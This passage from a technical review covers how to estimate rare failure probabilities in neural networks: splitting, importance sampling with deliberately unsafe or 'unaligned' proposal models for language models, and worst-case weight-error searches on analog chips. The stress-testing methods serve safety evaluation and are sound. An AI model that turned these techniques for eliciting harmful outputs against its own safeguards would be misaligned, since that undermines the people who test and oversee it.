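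Splitting's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. With 10,000 inputs, each one-in-ten share has a relative standard error of 3%, so the six steps for a one-in-a-million probability have a combined error of about 7% if the moves make the copies fully independent. At 1,000 moves per copy, splitting takes about 50 million runs of the network, compared with about 185 million for plain sampling at the same precision. For a probability of one in a trillion, splitting takes twelve steps and about 110 million runs, while plain sampling would take about 90 trillion runs.

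Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Mathematical verification had already shown that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 safety properties. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found no violation for eight of these. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328.

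They then estimated the probability that a random change of limited size would alter an image classifier's answer. For a classifier with about two million weights, each estimate took five to fifteen minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling with five million inputs. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them, and repeated runs gave almost identical results. For rarer failures, they had nothing to compare the estimates with.

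Runs can agree closely and still share a bias. Splitting is unbiased only if the moves produce fresh draws, but the copies may stay too close to the originals. Small colour photographs needed more moves than handwritten digits to reach similar accuracy. Webb and colleagues also found that keeping too large a share of the inputs at each step biased the results, and that keeping a tenth worked well.

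If a network cannot fail, the level never reaches zero and the process never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment, and report a failure probability of zero. This result doesn't prove that the network is safe, because the moves may have missed a region of failures.

Splitting needs only the network's outputs, but the score has to rise gradually as a failure approaches. It would fail on controller A, because A's ordinary landings all miss by exactly 1 m and none is closer to a 500 m miss than the rest. Fitted tails have the same weakness because both methods rely on near misses.

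### Three estimators for language models

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If every ratio in a 100-token answer is 1.1 because the proposal makes each token slightly too unlikely, the weight is about 14,000.

Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe variant of the model as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. A less safe variant produces more harmful answers, but it also differs more from the original model, which makes the importance weights less even. They therefore blend the two models and choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, using a criterion that favours low-variance estimates.

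Yang and colleagues introduced iterative unalignment, which trains the proposal. It starts with a copy of the original model and makes the chosen event more frequent, while penalising departures from the original. It strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. The method needs a measurable signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, but unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it does not need examples of the event.

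In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, using a method closer to splitting. They pause many answers at set points and sort them into groups, using the model's internal activity and later a score for the text so far. They then copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, suppose ten answers each have a weight of 0.1, with eight in one group and two in another. After rebalancing, each group has five answers, with weights of 0.16 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its variance depends on the grouping.

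| Method | Access needed | Comparison with brute force | Saving over plain sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe variant (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | 10,000 plain answers per request | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | Shown in graphs; most estimates close to brute force |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | Independent reference values, down to one in a billion | About 950 to 1,750 times less computing for one-token events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ | Typically within a factor of 15 in 95% of runs, from 128 outputs after training |
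| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activity, and the ability to pause and copy answers | About one million plain stories | At best 2.2 times fewer samples | Standard deviation of 1.6 times p at best |

These figures come from different models and events, so they do not rank the methods.

### How far the checks reach

Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of about 0.0001 from 500 answers. At that probability, 500 answers from plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. They checked their estimates against the 10,000 plain answers per request described in the last section, but left out every request for which none of those answers was harmful. This excluded 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore covers few probabilities far below 0.0001, where plain sampling most needs replacing.

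The brute-force estimates are uncertain when failures are few. If one of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure probability is 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Angell and colleagues discuss this uncertainty in a footnote, but the upper limit they give for 10 failures in 10,000 is misprinted as 0.00018. It should be about 0.0018.

The smallest published estimates are far too small to check by plain sampling. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, testers would need an average of 200 billion plain samples to see one failure. An estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero because none of the answers sampled from the proposal for that request were harmful, but the true probability could still be above zero. Errors by the automated judge also limit what can be measured. If it wrongly flags one in 50,000 harmless answers, even perfect sampling cannot reveal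 a true failure probability of one in a million.

Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing harmless events whose probabilities they could calculate separately. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of one particular token in a short text. For each text, they added up the probabilities the model gave that token at each position, stopping once the token appeared. The average of these sums over many texts is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the token appears at all. Texts without the token also contribute to this average, so the reference values for the rarest events had standard errors of only about 1%.

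They tested the method on 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, using events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Once the proposal distribution was trained, about 1,100 texts were typically enough for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

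The reduction in compute was much smaller for events that involved several tokens. It was at most 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a set order, and at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For more common events, training used more compute than it saved. For one sequence with a probability of about 0.0001, plain sampling needed less than half as much compute.

Harmful answers can take far more forms than three tokens in any order, and they have no ready-made signal to guide training, so it would be unwise to expect a 950-fold efficiency gain for them. Yang and colleagues say that evaluation on realistic failures is difficult because nobody has reliable reference probabilities for them.

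The evidence for weighted ensembles is weaker. In their main test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story from one innocent opening. Their best version's estimates averaged 0.0000129, with a standard deviation of 0.0000200. The reference value of 0.0000124 comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its standard error is about 28%. Liu and colleagues report errors of 1% to 4% for their best versions and 35% for Angell and colleagues' method, but differences this large could easily be due to chance.

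A 2.2-fold saving also understates how much a typical run improved. With the same number of samples, plain sampling would find no toxic story in about 84% of runs, compared with about 3% for the best weighted ensemble. The method's performance depended heavily on the choice of groups. With groups based only on a toxicity score for the unfinished text, it needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling.

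In a second test, on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the failure probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to be practical. For the two more common failures, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as plain sampling estimates would have with the same 1,024 answers. For the rarest failure, they varied less than half as much as plain sampling estimates would have.

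The strongest argument for weighted ensembles is that they can stay accurate when testers change the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues generated stories for a strict toxicity threshold, then reused them to estimate how often stories would cross lower ones. At the lowest threshold, two methods with purpose-built proposals, including Angell and colleagues', underestimated the probability by about 60%. Their proposals concentrated on the original kind of failure and rarely produced stories that were failures only under the lower threshold. Most versions of the weighted ensemble were within about 2% of the reference value.

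### How to score an estimator

The usual score for an estimator is its relative mean squared error, the average of (estimate/p − 1)² over repeated runs, where p is the true failure probability. Yang and colleagues object that this score penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. An estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the total, but an estimate of zero adds only 1. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore score 1, whereas plain sampling with 1,000 trials has a true score of about 1,000 when p is one in a million.

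The score is also unreliable in practice, because a few very large overestimates can dominate the true average yet not appear in a hundred test runs. Yang and colleagues saw this in their data, where the event with the worst estimates showed the greatest apparent improvement over plain sampling.

They use the quantile log error instead. For each run, they calculate how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the true p, in either direction, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error. The score is the 95th percentile of these errors. A score of 1 means that at least 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of p.

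This is a better measure of what a tester can expect from one run, but it ignores the worst 5% of runs and the direction of the errors. In the fog example, 95% of estimates would be within a factor of about four of the true p, but the score would not show that nearly all estimates are too low or that one in a hundred is 67 times too high. Researchers should therefore also report the median ratio of the estimate to p, which would be about one third here.

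### Models behind a commercial service

Outside testers of a commercial model can usually see only its answers, so they cannot use any of the three methods above in their current form. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might work without the model's weights if testers could supply the beginning of an answer and see the probabilities of the next token.

Testers can already apply importance sampling to prompts, because they control which prompts they send. Suppose 1% of prompts belong to a risky group that fails in 0.1% of trials, and the rest never fail. If testers draw half of their prompts from the risky group and give each failure there a weight of 0.02, a test with 10,000 trials will contain about five failures. Plain sampling would produce about one failure in every ten tests of that size. As with fog, testers should keep drawing some prompts from outside the group, in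 case it misses some risky ones.

This does not help when a single prompt rarely gets a harmful answer. In that case, testers without access to the model's probabilities have to use plain sampling or fit a curve to the answers they have.

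## Random trials compared with a deliberate search for the worst case

The methods in the last section estimate the failure probability p under the test distribution. A worst-case search instead looks for the most harmful conditions within fixed limits, however improbable. Random trials can come nowhere near such conditions, mainly because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### The distance to the nearest failure

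Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly, and noise adds an independent normal error with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, so that the failures fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat surface. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to that surface matters. This part is a single normal variable with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. If the surface is at distance D from the image, then

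p = Φ(−D/s), so D = −s·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If p is one in a million, the nearest failure is at a distance of 4.75s.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the total length of the noise is close to s × √150,528, or about 388s. A typical noisy image is therefore about 82 times as far from the original as the nearest failure. Yet only one in a million noisy images is a failure, because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, whereas a search can move directly towards it.

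Failures in random tests become rare very quickly as the noise weakens, even though the nearest failure stays equally close. The share of noisy images that fail is 16% if s equals D, 2.3% if s is half of D, and about one in 10²³ if s is a tenth of D.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this formula to argue that adversarial examples, the small harmful changes that attackers look for, are unsurprising. For images with 3,072 values and noise with s = 0.1, an error rate of 1% implies a failure at distance 0.23, while typical noise has length 5.5. A classifier would need an extremely low error rate in noise for its nearest failures to be far away.

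Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how far an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random step points towards the boundary, so the distance is roughly √d times D. For the colour image above, √d is again 388. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise on linear classifiers.

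Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly aimed noise. If an attacker can search within m randomly chosen directions, the distance falls to about √(d/m) times the minimum distance, D. When m is 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change 10 times the minimum, compared with 388 times for random noise.

### Where the half-space assumption breaks down

Real decision boundaries are curved, and the result that Fawzi and colleagues proved for them requires a radius of curvature at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions and m is the number of random dimensions searched. For a single random direction and a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about 750,000 times the distance. The curvature they measured in two-dimensional slices was low enough for searches over a thousandth of the dimensions, which require a radius of only 5,000 times the distance.

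They also compared predicted and measured distances for four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. The averages agreed to within 10%, but no search covered less than 1% of the dimensions, so the comparisons are good evidence about partly aimed noise and less direct evidence about purely random noise.

The formula for D can give a distance that is too short or too long. If the failures lay outside a sphere centred on the image and had a probability of one in a million, the nearest one would be about 391s away, not 4.75s. If they formed a thin spike, its tip could almost touch the image while p remained far below one in a million, and random trials would probably never land in the spike.

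Ford and colleagues tested the formula by finding the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies of each image failed. They then searched for the nearest failure. Most results were close to the half-space prediction. The largest deviations came from a network trained to resist attacks, whose nearest known failures were farther away than predicted. On one photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a failure with that label at distance 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. A prediction based on one kind of error may greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest failure of any kind.

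The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, limits the distance from noisy images to failures without any assumption about the boundary. If the noise has standard deviation s and a fraction p of noisy images fail, with p below one half, then at least half of all noisy images lie within −s·Φ⁻¹(p) of a failure, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, if 1% of noisy images fail, at least half are within 2.33s of a failure. The theorem applies to the noisy images, not the original, and gives only a maximum distance. A test without failures doesn't establish a minimum distance, because random samples could miss a narrow spike of failures that reaches close to the original image.

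### A worst-case search on analog chips

The same geometry applies to errors in a network's weights, with one dimension per weight. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) describes analog chips that represent each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. Inputs arrive as voltages, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along a shared wire. Because the conductances have errors, developers don't know how accurate a network will be on a particular chip until they put it there.

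Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, looked for the most harmful combination of these errors. They assumed that the chip checks each cell while writing to it, which keeps every weight within 0.03 of its intended value. For each of six image classifiers, they simulated 100,000 chips with random errors and also searched for the worst case within the same limits.

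| Network and images | Accuracy without errors | Lowest accuracy on 100,000 random chips | Lowest accuracy found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
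| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

Yan and colleagues report that the random runs had converged. In their field, about 10,000 runs are usually enough for a stable average, but a stable average is little evidence of how bad the extremes are. The two columns are also consistent with each other. The guarantee for the sample maximum implies, at 95% confidence, that at most 0.003% of chips with such random errors would be less accurate than the worst of the 100,000.

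A simplified network shows why the gap is so large. Suppose it has a million weights, and an error in any one of them changes the margin between the right label and its closest rival by the size of the error. If every error is 0.03 in the harmful direction, the margin falls by 30,000. If the errors are instead independent and uniform between −0.03 and 0.03, they mostly cancel, and the change in the margin has a standard deviation of only about 17. The chance that random errors lower the margin by even 1% of the maximum is about 10⁻⁶⁷.

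The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that does the most harm. Accuracy changes in jumps as the predicted labels of individual images change, so gradient descent does not work on it directly. Yan and colleagues therefore used a smoother score based on the gap between the right label's output and the highest output among the wrong labels. They added a penalty for the largest weight error and adjusted the penalty's strength until that error was within the limit. For LeNet, the search took 5.5 minutes, compared with 15 hours for the random runs. For VGG-16, it took less than three days, compared with about 218 days.

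The damaged LeNet's average confidence was also higher on the images it mislabelled (0.90) than on those it labelled correctly (0.47), so a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed most of its errors. It mislabelled most of the other digits as 1.

### How much a search result proves

A search proves that the harmful conditions it finds exist, at least in the simulation, but it may miss worse ones. Yan and colleagues also tried an earlier attack on weights, which reduced ConvNet's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten labels. A tester with only that attack might have taken 10% for the worst case, but the new search reached 4.27%.

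A year later, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) introduced a faster search that starts with no weight errors and increases them in fixed steps. Although it was meant as an approximation, it found an accuracy of 1.51% on ConvNet. On LeNet it did worse than the original search, reaching only 11.31% instead of 7.35%. A stronger search might still lower any entry in the table except those already at 0.00%.

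After a possible remedy is applied, a network may appear safer only because the search has become less effective on it. With that caveat, the 2022 results were discouraging. To keep the worst accuracy found within about five percentage points of normal, the chip would have to hold each weight to within 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet, which would make writing the weights very slow. Training the networks on the harmful errors raised the worst accuracy found for LeNet to 98%, but ResNet-18 reached only 35% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on Tiny ImageNet.

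For some networks, the evidence on training with ordinary random errors is unusable because the two papers report conflicting results. ConvNet's worst accuracy after such training is 63.71% in the 2022 paper and 3.71% in the 2023 paper.

### Whether such a chip would ever be made

One objection to the search is that no factory would ever produce the combination of errors it found. The three original researchers raised this objection themselves, with two new colleagues, in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023). They put the probability of such a worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and concluded that it can be safely ignored in ordinary natural environments. They attribute the figure to the 2022 paper, but that paper's main text contains no such calculation.

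The simplified network above makes a figure like this plausible for the worst chip. But a buyer needs to know the probability of getting any chip that is too inaccurate to use, and such chips vastly outnumber the single worst one. On Tiny ImageNet, random errors alone reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 65% to 25% on one of the 100,000 chips. The random runs are consistent with up to 30 chips in a million falling below 25%. Multilevel splitting might narrow this range, because accuracy falls gradually as errors become more harmful, but neither paper tried it.

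Such tiny probabilities also depend on the errors being independent. The 2022 paper assumes this but notes that fabrication defects can cause correlated errors across a chip. Correlated errors cancel less, so a damaging combination could be much more likely than calculated. The probability of the same errors arising by chance is also irrelevant if somebody can tamper with the weights.

Yan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that makers of safety-critical systems may need to measure the accuracy of every programmed chip instead of a random sample. This seems the most practical answer, because makers can test each programmed chip's errors directly without knowing how rare bad chips are. They would have to repeat the measurement if the conductances drift with age.

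### Designing for the worst 1% of chips

Yan, Qin and colleagues proposed replacing worst-case performance with the k-th percentile performance, the accuracy that only the worst k% of chips fall below. They recommended a small k, such as 1. With 300 simulated chips, which they described as common practice, the estimate of the 1st percentile would be roughly the third-lowest accuracy and therefore noisy.

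They also developed a training method, TRICE, to improve this percentile. Designers often add normal random errors to the weights during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. TRICE replaces every error above a chosen threshold with the threshold itself, which makes the errors negative on average. The reason comes from an approximation for a small error x in one weight:

loss ≈ f + f′x + f″x²/2,

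where f is the loss without errors and f′ and f″ are its first and second derivatives. If the errors average zero, the middle term vanishes from the average loss, so training has no direct effect on f′. Yan, Qin and colleagues conclude from their analysis that a better percentile requires a larger f′, and errors with a negative average push training in that direction.

This conclusion is surprising because a steep slope normally makes a network more sensitive to small errors. The analysis also changes only one weight at a time. The measured results are better evidence for the method. Compared with the best earlier methods, TRICE raised the 1st percentile of accuracy by up to 15% for LeNet on handwritten digits, and by up to 25% for VGG-8 and 26% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are the largest gains over a range of settings, so typical gains were smaller.

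The 2023 follow-up by Yan, Hu and Shi combined TRICE with training on harmful errors found by a fast search. At the lowest of four error levels, ConvNet's worst accuracy was 12% with ordinary training, 34% with TRICE and 56% with the combination. At three times that level, the figures were 1.5%, 4% and 10%. TRICE, which trains for a percentile, therefore also helped against the worst errors found, but the network was still unusable at the higher level.

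In their March 2026 summary, Qin and colleagues still present the search as evidence that averages hide catastrophic failures, but they say the extreme combinations may be "exceedingly rare" and hard to design for. They prefer the 1st percentile as a stable target. They also recommend checking only the weights whose errors would increase the loss most, and stopping once the chip is accurate enough, which takes much less time than checking every weight.

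1st-percentile performance is a sensible target for a factory that can discard bad chips. If the factory ships every chip, the same target is a weak safety standard, because 10,000 chips in a million may fall below it, with no limit on how far.

### Sampling, search and formal verification

A third approach, formal verification, uses mathematical proof to cover every case in a bounded set. A simple version calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network's margin is 2a − b, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The margin is then between 1.2 and 1.8, so it is positive for every permitted combination, including those no trial or search has tested.

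The ranges tend to grow too wide as the calculation passes through the network. If a later step subtracts b from itself, the answer is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies as unrelated. After many such steps, the final range may include failures that cannot happen. More precise methods track these relationships, but they need much more computing time, which often makes them impractical for large networks.

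| Method | Question it answers | If it finds a failure | If it finds no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | How often does unaimed variation cause a failure? | The trials give an estimate of p | p has an upper bound of about 3/N |
| Search | Can anything within the limits cause a failure, and how bad is it? | A failure exists, but its probability is unknown | A better search might still find one |
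| Formal verification | Is every case within the limits safe? | A concrete failure settles the question | The set is safe if the proof is complete, and undecided otherwise |

Random trials suit disturbances that nobody controls, such as gusts or manufacturing errors, when a small failure rate is acceptable. A search for the worst case is better when an attacker can choose the conditions, or when a single failure within the permitted range would break a safety limit. Testers can also combine the two, as Roy and colleagues did on their optical processor.

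Of the three methods, only verification can show that no failure exists, and it can do so only within the limits it assumes. A proof that a chip tolerates weight errors of up to 0.03 would not apply if any weight drifted by 0.04.
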